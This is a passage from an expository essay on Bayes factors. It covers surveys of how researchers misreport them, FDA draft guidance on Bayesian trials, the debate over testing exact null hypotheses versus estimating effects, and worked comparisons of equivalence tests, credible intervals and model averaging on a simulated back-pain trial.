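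### What the surveys cannot show

Nobody knows how well the 167 articles represent the field. Wong and colleagues included the phrase "Bayesian test" in their search terms partly to keep the work manageable, since it reduced the results from about 13,000 to about 400. The searches ended in 2021, so the sample doesn't include articles published since.

Both surveys also counted articles rather than conclusions, so an article with one careless sentence counts as much as one whose main claim depends on a mistake. Neither recalculated results under other priors or examined how many conclusions a correct reading would have changed. The figure of 89.2 per cent therefore measures the quality of reporting, not the share of findings that are wrong.

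Judgements of the same articles changed between surveys. Wong and colleagues found that 16 of 73 articles drew conclusions from an inconclusive Bayes factor. The 2024 survey included the same 73 articles and used almost the same range for "inconclusive", but found only 6 such cases among all 167. At least ten articles that failed by the earlier standard must therefore have passed by the later one. The 2024 survey counted abstracts separately, but that is unlikely to explain so large a fall. The researchers then checked individual results and found 14 misreadings among 429 Bayes factors between 1/3 and 3 (3.3 per cent). They were surprised, having expected the mistake to be more common where there was an opportunity to make it.

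### When "supports the null" misleads

A sentence can follow every rule for reporting Bayes factors and still give readers the wrong idea. Simonsohn (2019), in *Bayes Factors in Ten Recent Psych Science Papers*, looked at the ten latest empirical papers in the journal *Psychological Science* that contained the phrase "Bayes factor". Most seemed to use it to interpret non-significant findings as support for the null, and all ten used a default alternative. He then reanalysed the first three:

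| Study | BF01 | What the confidence interval allows |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in pointing at tilted objects, 16 participants | 4.2 | Effects from −0.32 to 0.67 standard deviations |
| Heart rate after a card game | 3.8 | Effects from −0.18 to 0.48 standard deviations |
| Children returning a favour, where chance is 25% | 5.3 | A rate of at most 32% |

All three Bayes factors are above 3, so by the usual convention they support the null. In the pointing study, however, the data are 1.3 times as probable if the true effect is 0.2 standard deviations as if it is zero. The paper calls the two conditions equivalent, although the interval includes effects that most psychologists would consider substantial. Only the study of children comes close to showing that any effect is too small to matter. In 28 per cent of cases, the children gave their sticker to the partner who had earlier given them one,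 and the data rule out a much higher rate.

Simonsohn concludes that default Bayes factors make inconclusive findings look like support for the null. A BF01 of 4.2 correctly indicates that the pointing errors are more probable under a zero effect than under an alternative that makes large effects likely. The data are evidence against large effects but inconclusive about small ones, and the phrase "supports the null" hides this difference. He proposes a chart that shows, for every possible true effect, how probable the data are under that effect relative to zero. The Bayes factor is the average of the heights on this chart, weighted by the prior, so readers can see which effects are responsible for it.

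Three papers are too few to show how often this happens, and a known critic of default tests selected and judged them. But the third paper strengthens his argument, because its Bayes factor is only slightly larger than the others while its data are far more informative. A confidence interval beside each Bayes factor would have shown this difference.

### Are p-values misread less often?

Advocates have often presented Bayesian methods as a cure for the misreading of p-values, arguing that these methods give researchers the kind of answer they want. *Bayesian inference for psychology. Part I*, for example, sets out ten advantages of the approach. Wong and colleagues ran an experiment, modelled on earlier studies of p-values, to test whether researchers understand Bayesian answers better.

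Those studies had produced dismal results. In 2002 the psychologists Heiko Haller and Stefan Krauss asked students and staff at German universities to judge six statements about a significant result, all of them false. Every student and 80 per cent of those who taught statistics accepted at least one.

Wong and colleagues invited 579 researchers who had published on Bayes factors to judge 11 statements about an imaginary trial of three drugs, with BF10 values of 2, 20 and 0.1. Of these, 108 gave complete answers, including 35 psychology researchers and 57 experts in statistics or methodology. The psychologists chose what Wong and colleagues considered the best answer to 7.1 statements on average, and the experts to 7.8. Answering "don't know" every time would have scored 5.

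Most of the psychologists (63 per cent) and 40 per cent of the experts agreed with the statement that a BF10 of 20 makes the alternative 20 times more probable than the null. Some may have assumed even prior odds, but the question did not mention prior odds. Only 9 of the 108 respondents concluded that a drug with a BF10 of 2 had no effect.

Respondents scored lowest on the statement that there was evidence in favour of the null for the drug with a BF10 of 0.1. Wong and colleagues marked it as false because it does not mention the alternative, so the 88 per cent of respondents who agreed with it were marked wrong. This is too strict, because the question had already described the alternative, and a Bayes factor of 10 against it is evidence for the null on any of the usual scales. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that others may disagree with their answers.

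These results cannot be compared directly with those of Haller and Krauss. The share of people who make at least one mistake depends on how many statements they judge and how hard the statements are. Haller and Krauss offered no "don't know" option. Their respondents had probably also received formal training in p-values, whereas many users of Bayes factors are likely to be self-taught. One person Wong and colleagues invited replied that an expert had done the Bayesian analysis, and another said they knew nothing about Bayes factors. But people who felt sure of their knowledge may have been more willing to take part in the survey, which would make its error rates too low.

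Published articles are also hard to compare. In 2019 Valentin Amrhein and two colleagues reported in *Nature* that about half of 791 articles from five journals had wrongly taken a non-significant result to mean no effect. Between 4 and 22 per cent of articles made the corresponding mistake with inconclusive Bayes factors, depending on the survey. This suggests that people who report Bayes factors make this mistake less often, but different judges applied different standards to articles from different fields.

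Reading a Bayes factor as posterior odds will also usually mislead less than reading a p-value as the probability of the null, unless the null began as much more or much less probable than the alternative. If the prior odds are even, the Bayes factor equals the posterior odds, so the reader gets the right answer. With the same even odds, a reader who takes a p-value of 0.05 to mean a 5 per cent probability for the null is far off, because that probability is at least 29 per cent for any prior on the effect size that is symmetric about zero and does not rise away from it.

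### Eleven issues, or some advantages?

The surveys grew out of a theoretical dispute. In *A Review of Issues About Null Hypothesis Bayesian Testing*, Tendeiro and Kiers (2019) listed 11 possible limitations and misreadings of Bayes factors that test a point null, from the difficulty of the computation to the influence of priors. They still considered the method an improvement on p-values, but argued that researchers should emphasize the posterior probabilities of the hypotheses more, because only these directly answer the questions researchers usually ask.

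Tendeiro illustrates the point with two imaginary researchers who see the same BF01 of 32. Anna began with even odds, so she now gives the null a probability of 97 per cent. Ben had given the null only a 1 per cent chance, so he raises it to 24 per cent and still favours the alternative.

Van Ravenzwaaij and Wagenmakers (2022), in *Advantages Masquerading as “Issues” in Bayesian Hypothesis Testing*, replied that the review was scholarly but too pessimistic. They agreed with many of its recommendations but thought that several of the issues were strengths. The story of Anna and Ben can be read as an example. Both of them can use an article's Bayes factor of 32 directly, but if the article reports only that the null has a probability of 97 per cent, Ben first has to work backwards from Anna's opinion.

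This is a good reason to publish the Bayes factor, but it doesn't answer the complaint about practice. Ben can do the calculation only if he knows he needs to, and the surveys suggest that many readers don't know this. A short table of posterior probabilities for several prior odds would accommodate readers with different priors and also address the complaint.

Another issue on the list is that a large Bayes factor does not mean that the favoured hypothesis is probably correct, or even useful, because both hypotheses may be bad. Mayo raises the same objection. Tendeiro therefore recommends thinking about the evidence for or against a model instead of whether it is true. Defenders of Bayes factors can accept all of this. P-values avoid the problem only because rejecting the null does not show which alternative is right.

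Tendeiro and Kiers (2022) defended the main premises of their review in a rejoinder, *On the white, the black, and the many shades of gray*, and found "too many 'issues'" in the reply to let it pass. The two sides are closer on interpretation than this tone suggests. Both hold that a Bayes factor updates the odds and is not itself the odds, and both want researchers to think instead of following a ritual. They disagree more deeply over whether researchers should test hypotheses at all when they could estimate effects.

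### What guidelines and journals ask for

The 2024 survey ends with a checklist of 12 steps for authors. It asks them to:

- state both hypotheses and the full prior for every parameter, with reasons
- state the prior odds if they want to report how probable a hypothesis is
- write BF01 or BF10, so that readers know which hypothesis is in the numerator
- vary both the width and the centre of the prior
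- report the estimated effect with a credible interval, the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval

The other steps include checking the model's assumptions and naming the software. The developers of JASP had published reporting guidelines in 2021. Authors who followed such a list would avoid most of the faults counted in the surveys, but they could still choose a poor prior, even if they described it fully.

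Word limits need not prevent authors from reporting this much detail. Only three of the ten articles that described their priors incompletely appeared in journals with a strict limit, and authors can put whatever doesn't fit in an online supplement. Journals could require the checklist, as its developers suggest. Some journals have gone further. *Basic and Applied Social Psychology*, for example, banned significance tests in 2015 and left its editors to judge Bayesian analyses case by case. Tendeiro doubts that a change of method would be enough, since nobody has shown that evidence for a null makes editors more willing to publish null results, and researchers can try several priors just as they can try several significance tests.

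### What the US drug regulator asks for

Medical regulators have more power than journals to dictate an analysis. In January 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves new medicines, issued draft guidance on Bayesian trials, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026). The guidance is not binding, and the trade newsletter Clinical Leader still called it a draft in June (*FDA's Draft Guidance On Bayesian Methods*, 2026). Ji (2026), in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, stresses that the guidance does more than permit Bayesian methods, because companies must also justify their priors, set explicit criteria for success and show in advance how the trial is likely to perform.

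The guidance does not mention Bayes factors. Its usual criterion for success is a posterior probability:

Pr(d > a) > c

Here d is the size of the treatment effect, a is the smallest effect that would count as a benefit, and c is the probability required to conclude that the drug works. The company must justify both a and c. This criterion addresses the question that Tendeiro and Kiers think researchers usually have in mind, and it doesn't require assigning a positive prior probability to an effect of exactly zero.

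The choice can reverse a trial's conclusion. If a is zero, c is 97.5 per cent and the prior is flat, a trial with a normally distributed estimate succeeds whenever z is above 1.96, exactly as in a one-sided test at the 0.025 level. But with 10,000 observations and a z just above 1.96, the Bayes factor with a unit-information prior would favour no effect by about 15 to 1.

The FDA also still uses error rates. In some trials, such as those that use Bayesian methods only to adapt the design as results come in, companies can choose c so that the chance of approving a useless drug stays below a fixed level, typically 2.5 per cent. Simulations show whether a complicated design meets this limit. If the trial includes early looks at the data, the company must set a criterion for each look. These requirements are much stricter than the view that a Bayesian may stop at any time and simply report the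 odds.

Other trials borrow information from earlier research, and for these the FDA may agree to judge the posterior probability directly. The main trial of Rebyota, a treatment for recurrent gut infections that the agency approved in 2022, combined its own results with those of a smaller earlier trial. Borrowing usually raises the rate of false positives above 2.5 per cent, because the prior already favours a benefit. In its guidance, the FDA therefore considers how often a declaration of success would be correct, averaged over a range of plausible priors.

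The prior can determine the outcome of such a trial. Suppose a new trial puts a drug's benefit at 1.5 standard errors above zero. With a flat prior, the probability of some benefit is 93 per cent, below the 97.5 per cent threshold. A prior based on earlier trials, with a mean of 2 standard errors and a standard deviation of 1.5, raises the probability to 97.7 per cent. A sceptical prior, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, lowers it to 86 per cent. The FDA wants companies to specify the prior before the trial, discuss contrary evidence, and report the result under other reasonable priors. Most of the psychology articles in the surveys did none of this, but no regulator required them to, and usually much less was at stake.

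## Should an exact null be tested, or the effect estimated?

The FDA's criterion gives no special weight to an effect of exactly zero, whereas Jeffreys's tests assign it half the prior probability. If exact nulls are almost never true, such a test compares the alternative with a hypothesis that nobody believes, and researchers would do better to estimate the size of the effect.

### The objection to exact nulls

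In *I hate Bayes factors (when they're used for null hypothesis significance testing)*, Gelman argues that models built on point hypotheses typically make no sense, whether the test uses a Bayes factor or a p-value. Any two groups of people probably differ a little in almost everything, so a test of "no difference" mainly shows whether the sample was large enough to detect the difference. Gelman would often rather know whether an effect is positive or negative. A commenter on his post *So-called Bayesian hypothesis testing is just as bad as regular hypothesis testing* (2011) replied that a Bayes factor can also compare the two signs, which is true, although that comparison doesn't need an exact null.

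Robert objects to the prior probability of one half. He argues that scientists' opinions about whole models are at best qualitative and that an even split between two hypotheses gives no guidance when there are many. Tendeiro and Henk Kiers doubt that exact nulls are realistic and think psychologists test far too much. They want researchers to report the size of an effect and the uncertainty about it, neither of which a Bayes factor provides.

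Frequentists have the same complaint. The psychologists Paul Meehl and Jacob Cohen both argued that exact nulls are practically always false. Meehl pointed out a paradox that follows. Physical theories often predict a specific number, so more precise data make the test harder to pass. Many psychological theories predict only that some difference exists, so if every null is slightly false, more data make the test easier to pass. Large samples cause the same problem for Bayes factors. With a million observations and an observed effect of 0.01 standard deviations, the Bayes factor against an effect of exactly zero exceeds 10¹⁸ under a unit-information prior, though the effect may be far too small to matter.

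### Jeffreys's reply

Jeffreys held that the data must support adding a new parameter before anyone estimates it. Bayesian Spectacles' *The Hypothesis-Testing Philosophy of Harold Jeffreys Expressed As a 13-Word Slogan* quotes his rule that investigators should treat variation as random unless they have "positive evidence to the contrary". An investigator can always add another term to a law, and the estimate of its coefficient will almost never be exactly zero, so someone who keeps every estimate never arrives at a law. Unnecessary terms also make the fitted values less accurate. Fitting 50 unnecessary coefficients to 100 observations by least squares raises the average squared error of the fitted values by half the variance of a single observation.

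This argument holds even if the null is not exactly true. Jeffreys wrote that the test is whether an alternative is "likely to give an improvement in representing future data". Suppose the true effect is θ and its estimate has a standard error of s. Guessing that the effect is zero gives a squared error of θ², while using the estimate gives an average squared error of s². Zero is therefore the better guess on average whenever θ is smaller in magnitude than s, even if θ is not exactly zero.

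Advocates of estimation can reply that good prediction does not require a test, because researchers can use a value between zero and the raw estimate. With a normal prior centred on zero, whose standard deviation is τ, the Bayesian estimate is the raw estimate multiplied by τ²/(τ² + s²), where s is the standard error of the raw estimate. If the prior describes the effects that occur in the field, the Bayesian estimate has a smaller average squared error than either zero or the raw estimate.

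But with a smooth prior, one can never conclude that a law holds, because every exact value has probability zero both before and after the data are seen. This is a new form of Broad's problem. Jeffreys's reply is strongest for someone who wants to know whether a law is true, and weaker for someone who only wants good predictions.

### The exact null as an approximation

Defenders of exact nulls also argue that "zero" is shorthand for "too small to detect". In Bayesian Spectacles' *Redefine Statistical Significance Part IX*, Wagenmakers and Gronau borrow an example from Jerome Cornfield, who asked whether whisky cures snakebite. Someone sure that it does not may still hesitate to bet that the difference in deaths is exactly zero. Cornfield answered that "ineffective" means a difference below some tiny amount, perhaps one death in a decade, and that testing this hypothesis gives nearly the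 same result as testing exact zero.

The approximation is good when the effects that the exact null stands in for are small relative to the standard error. If we replace the exact null with a normal distribution around zero whose standard deviation is a quarter of the standard error, a result with a z of 1.96 becomes only 9 per cent more probable under the null. If the standard deviation is two standard errors and z is 5, the result is almost 10,000 times as probable under the wider null as under the exact one. The defence therefore works for most small studies but fails in very large ones, where even negligible effects are many standard errors from zero.

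Wagenmakers and Gronau offer another argument to readers who think the null is not even approximately true. In *Redefine Statistical Significance Part X*, on Bayesian Spectacles, they call the exact null the statistical form of a sceptic's position. They argue that a researcher who announces a new phenomenon must show that the data are evidence against its absence, and that data must be weak if they cannot discredit a wildly inaccurate hypothesis. This is a good reason to run the test, but evidence against the null means little to anyone who never believed it.

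Whether to test an exact null depends more on the subject than on any general rule. A physical theory may require an exact value. The standard model of cosmology, for example, requires dark energy to be constant, so testing whether it is constant addresses a question physicists have. In Bem's experiments, a hit rate of exactly 50 per cent is also credible, since no known mechanism would produce precognition. But a slight fault in the randomisation could shift the rate without any precognition, so a test with a huge sample might reject the null for an uninteresting reason.

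For most drugs, it makes more sense to estimate the effect than to test an exact null. A drug that reaches a large trial usually has some biological action, and patients need to know whether its benefit outweighs its cost and side effects. Testing an exact null is more reasonable for a remedy with no plausible mechanism, such as whisky for snakebite.

### One trial, four methods

On his blog Data Colada, Simonsohn writes that he would accept that the minimum wage does not raise unemployment if the estimate were close enough to zero to rule out any effect that mattered. Harms and Lakens (2018), in *Making 'null effects' informative*, simulated a trial that is useful for comparing several methods of answering this kind of question. Half of 664 patients with back pain attend a meditation class and half go on a waiting list. On a 100 mm pain scale, the average falls by 2.30 mm in the first group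 and 0.39 mm in the second. The benefit is 1.91 mm, with a standard error of 1.16 mm. The p-value is 0.10, so the test does not reject an effect of exactly zero.

To calculate a credible interval, an analyst starts with a prior on the size of the benefit, updates it with the data, and reports the range that holds most of the posterior probability. Here the 95 per cent interval runs from −0.3 to 4.2 mm, so the class may do nothing or may help slightly. The interval alone cannot show that an effect is absent, because someone has to decide how large an effect must be to matter.

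The psychologist John Kruschke bases a decision on the interval by comparing it with a region of practical equivalence, the range of effects too small to matter. Harms and Lakens set this region at 9 mm either side of zero, because patients start to report feeling "slightly better" at about that difference. If the 95 per cent interval lies entirely inside the region, as the meditation interval easily does, the researcher accepts zero for practical purposes. If it lies entirely outside, the researcher rejects zero, and otherwise remains undecided.

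A frequentist equivalence test reverses the usual roles. Its null hypothesis is that the effect is large enough to matter, and the researcher tries to reject it. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, recommends a procedure with two one-sided tests:

- against a benefit of 9 mm or more: t = (9 − 1.91)/1.16 = 6.1
- against a harm of 9 mm or more: t = (9 + 1.91)/1.16 = 9.4

Both tests must be significant, and the larger p-value is the result. Here both p-values are far below the trial's alpha of 0.01, so the researcher can act as if any effect is smaller than 9 mm. If the class changed pain by 9 mm or more, the researcher would reach this conclusion in at most 1 per cent of trials.

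An interval-null Bayes factor compares the hypothesis that the effect is inside the region with the hypothesis that it is outside. *Bayesian Hodges-Lehmann tests for statistical equivalence in the two-sample setting* describes versions by Morey, van Ravenzwaaij and their colleagues. One way to calculate this Bayes factor is to spread a single prior over all effects, then divide the odds that the effect is inside the region after the data by the same odds before the data. A normal prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of 15 mm, about the spread of individual patients' scores, puts 45 per cent of its weight inside the region, which is odds of 0.82 to 1. After the data, the odds are about 2.4 billion to 1, so the Bayes factor is about 3 billion.

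Harms and Lakens calculated a Bayes factor comparing an effect of exactly zero with an alternative based on earlier psychological treatments for back pain, centred on a benefit of 0.62 standard deviations. BF01 was 2.95, which is only weak evidence for zero. This does not contradict the other results, because the trial rules out a benefit of 9 mm, but a benefit of 2 mm would fit the data better than no benefit.

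### The margin decides

These conclusions depend heavily on the margin, and Harms and Lakens used two. They chose the sample size on the assumption that the smallest worthwhile effect was 0.30 standard deviations, which is about 4.5 mm, but then tested for equivalence at 9 mm. Several margins give these results for the same trial, with the 15 mm prior for both Bayesian columns:

| Margin either side of zero | Equivalence test, p-value | Is the 95% credible interval inside? | Probability that the effect is inside | Bayes factor for "inside" |
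|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 mm | below 0.000001 | Yes | over 99.9999% | about 3 billion |
| 4.5 mm | 0.013 | Yes | 98.8% | 260 |
| 3 mm | 0.17 | No | 83% | 26 |
| 1 mm | 0.78 | No | 21% | 4.8 |
| 0 (exact null) | not possible | No | 0 | 3.4 |

At 4.5 mm, Kruschke's rule accepts zero for practical purposes, but the equivalence test is not significant at the trial's alpha of 0.01. They disagree only because that alpha is stricter than 0.05, at which the equivalence test would pass. With a prior this wide, the posterior probability that the effect is outside the margin is close to the equivalence test's p-value, just as one-sided p-values are close to posterior probabilities about an effect's direction.

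With a margin of 1 mm, the Bayes factor favours a negligible effect by 4.8 to 1, yet the posterior probability of a negligible effect is only 21 per cent, because the prior gave that narrow range just 5 per cent. As the margin shrinks to zero, the Bayes factor approaches the one for an exact null, while the posterior probability falls to zero. Reporting the Bayes factor without the probability could easily mislead readers who never gave zero special weight.

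The interval-null Bayes factor also remains sensitive to the prior. Increasing the prior's standard deviation from 15 mm to 150 mm raises the Bayes factor at a margin of 4.5 mm from 260 to about 3,100, but barely changes the posterior probability that the effect is within the margin. The posterior probability is therefore easier to interpret and more stable for a question about practical importance.

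Published studies are rarely as informative as this trial. *Replication of null results* (Pawel, Heyard and colleagues, 2024) re-examined 15 null results that a cancer biology project had repeated. The project had counted 11 as successful replications because both the original and the repeat were non-significant. With a generous margin of 0.74 standard deviations, only 4 of the 15 pairs passed an equivalence test in both studies. Only one pair had a BF01 above 3 in both studies, and it narrowly failed the equivalence test, so no pair met both standards.

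The two methods clearly disagreed on three effects from one paper. The original study had 514 observations and the replication had 1,153, which was enough data to provide evidence against an effect of exactly zero but not against a small one. Pawel and colleagues think it is a mistake to ask which method is better, because the two are used to answer different questions. They recommend using both, and choosing the margin and the prior before seeing the data.

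Ruling out small effects requires precise estimates. *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* gives a model report of an experiment on memory load that uses a margin of 0.20 standard deviations. The observed effect is only 0.02, but the upper end of the 90 per cent interval rounds to 0.20. A slightly larger observed effect would have left the result undecided.

### Estimating a weight instead of choosing a model

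Kamary, Mengersen and colleagues (2014), in *Bayesian hypothesis testing as a mixture estimation model*, propose replacing the test altogether. If f₁ and f₂ are the distributions that two models give for a single observation, they combine them as

f(x) = w × f₁(x) + (1 − w) × f₂(x)

The weight w is the proportion of observations that come from the first model. The researcher gives w a prior between 0 and 1, fits the combined model, and reports the posterior distribution of w. As data accumulate, that distribution concentrates near 1 if the first model is true and near 0 if the second is true.

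The method needs no prior probability for either model and no marginal likelihoods. It also allows improper priors on parameters that the models share, and it can indicate that neither model is right. Kamary and colleagues simulated data from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.7, then compared two wrong models, a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and a double-exponential distribution. The estimated weight of the normal model settled between 0.1 and 0.4. The ordinary posterior probability ranged from near 0 to near 1 across the simulated data sets, which could have persuaded a researcher that one of the wrong models was right.

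This is an advantage if scientists rarely have the true model among their candidates, as Navarro (2023) argues in *A personal essay on Bayes factors*. Navarro still finds Bayes factors useful when the priors are trustworthy, the models are well understood and the calculation is accurate, but distrusts any attempt to automate the choice.

The mixture method's results also depend on the prior for the weight w. Kamary and colleagues simulated 10,000 observations from a logistic model, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, and compared it with the similar probit model. The estimated weight of the true model was 0.998 with one prior on w and 0.836 with the prior they recommend as a default. They point out that the prior's influence disappears as the sample grows. But by their theorem, when the null is exact, lies inside a larger model and fixes one parameter, the prior must put enough probability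 near w = 1. Otherwise the method never settles on a true null, however much data there is. The default prior meets this condition.

The mixture also changes the question. A weight of 0.7 is easy to interpret if a drug works for some patients and not for others. It is harder to interpret when the models are rival laws, since nobody supposes that gravity follows one law for 70 per cent of observations and another for the rest. In the meditation trial, the two components would differ by perhaps a tenth of a standard deviation, so it would be hard to tell from the data which patients belonged to which component, and the weight would remain very uncertain. Robert (2022), in *50 shades of Bayesian testing of hypotheses*, still prefers the mixture because it measures support without forcing a choice between the models.

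### Averaging over the hypotheses

A researcher can also keep the exact null without accepting or rejecting it. Model averaging combines the estimates or predictions made under each hypothesis, weighting each one by that hypothesis's posterior probability. Jeffreys knew of the idea and may have introduced it.

In the meditation trial, suppose that zero has half of the prior probability and the normal prior with a standard deviation of 15 mm has the rest. BF01 is 3.4, so the probability of no effect is 77 per cent. If there is an effect, the estimated benefit is 1.90 mm, and the averaged estimate is

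(0.77 × 0) + (0.23 × 1.90) = 0.43 mm

The same calculation gives a 22 per cent probability that the class helps and a 1 per cent probability that it harms. Testing and estimation then both summarise one distribution, which has a spike at zero and a spread of other values around it.

Tendeiro and Kiers replace the spike with a narrow block of probability around zero, which they call a chimney. In their example, with 40 observations and an observed effect of 0.15 standard deviations, the exact-null BF01 is 4.13. With a chimney from −0.1 to 0.1, the posterior odds that the effect lies in that range are 3.81 to 1. They can also report that the effect has an 18 per cent probability of exceeding 0.1 and a 4 per cent probability of exceeding 0.3. They conclude that estimation offers everything a Bayes factor does and more.

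The arithmetic is right, but the prior still gives values near zero special treatment. Someone who rejects the lump of probability at zero because the effect is surely not negligible should reject the chimney too. The averaged estimate also depends on the prior for the other effects. If we narrow that prior's standard deviation from 15 mm to 3 mm, the estimated benefit in the meditation trial doubles to 0.9 mm. Averaging lets the researcher avoid treating one hypothesis as certain, but it doesn't determine the prior probability of zero.

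### What Lakens and Wagenmakers agreed on

*P-values vs. Bayes Factors* (Lakens, 2021) describes a debate between Daniël Lakens and Wagenmakers at a meeting in Leiden in August 2021. Lakens argued that most articles make claims, and that science needs a procedure that limits how many of these claims are wrong and leads everyone to the same conclusion whatever they believed beforehand. For a claim that an effect is absent, he recommended an equivalence test with a known error rate. He thought Bayes factors were a coherent way to update personal beliefs but a poor way to establish claims collectively.

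Lakens saw a place for prior beliefs in three situations: when there are too few data to keep error rates low, when the prior information is certainly correct, and when a decision, such as which study to run next, affects only the person making it.

Wagenmakers regards evidence and decisions as separate problems. In a later talk, he called the mistake of turning a scientific inference into a decision a "Type D error" (Wagenmakers, 2025). He quoted the psychologist William Rozeboom, who held that a rational person does not choose whether to accept a hypothesis, because the evidence determines how strongly to believe it. On this view, an equivalence test can guide action, but a researcher who wants to know how strongly the data support a hypothesis needs a Bayes factor.

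Lakens also argued that critics of a frequentist study have to discuss its data and design, whereas critics of a Bayesian one can waste their time on the prior. His example was the dispute over Bem's experiments. Wagenmakers agreed in hindsight that the prior in his main analysis had not been the best choice, but he still defended the conclusion. Lakens's complaint also applies to equivalence tests, because critics can argue over the margin for just as long as over a prior. In Harms and Lakens's trial, the two margins, 9 mm and 4.5 mm, lead to opposite results at an alpha of 0.01.

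The two men disagreed less about practice. Lakens reports that p-values and Bayes factors often agree, and that poor measures and badly justified sample sizes do more damage than the choice between them. Both men welcomed a compromise that the statistician Leonard Held had raised. Before collecting data, a researcher simulates the study to find the Bayes factor threshold that keeps the rate of false claims below a chosen level. The researcher then uses that threshold to decide what to claim, and reports the Bayes factor as the evidence.
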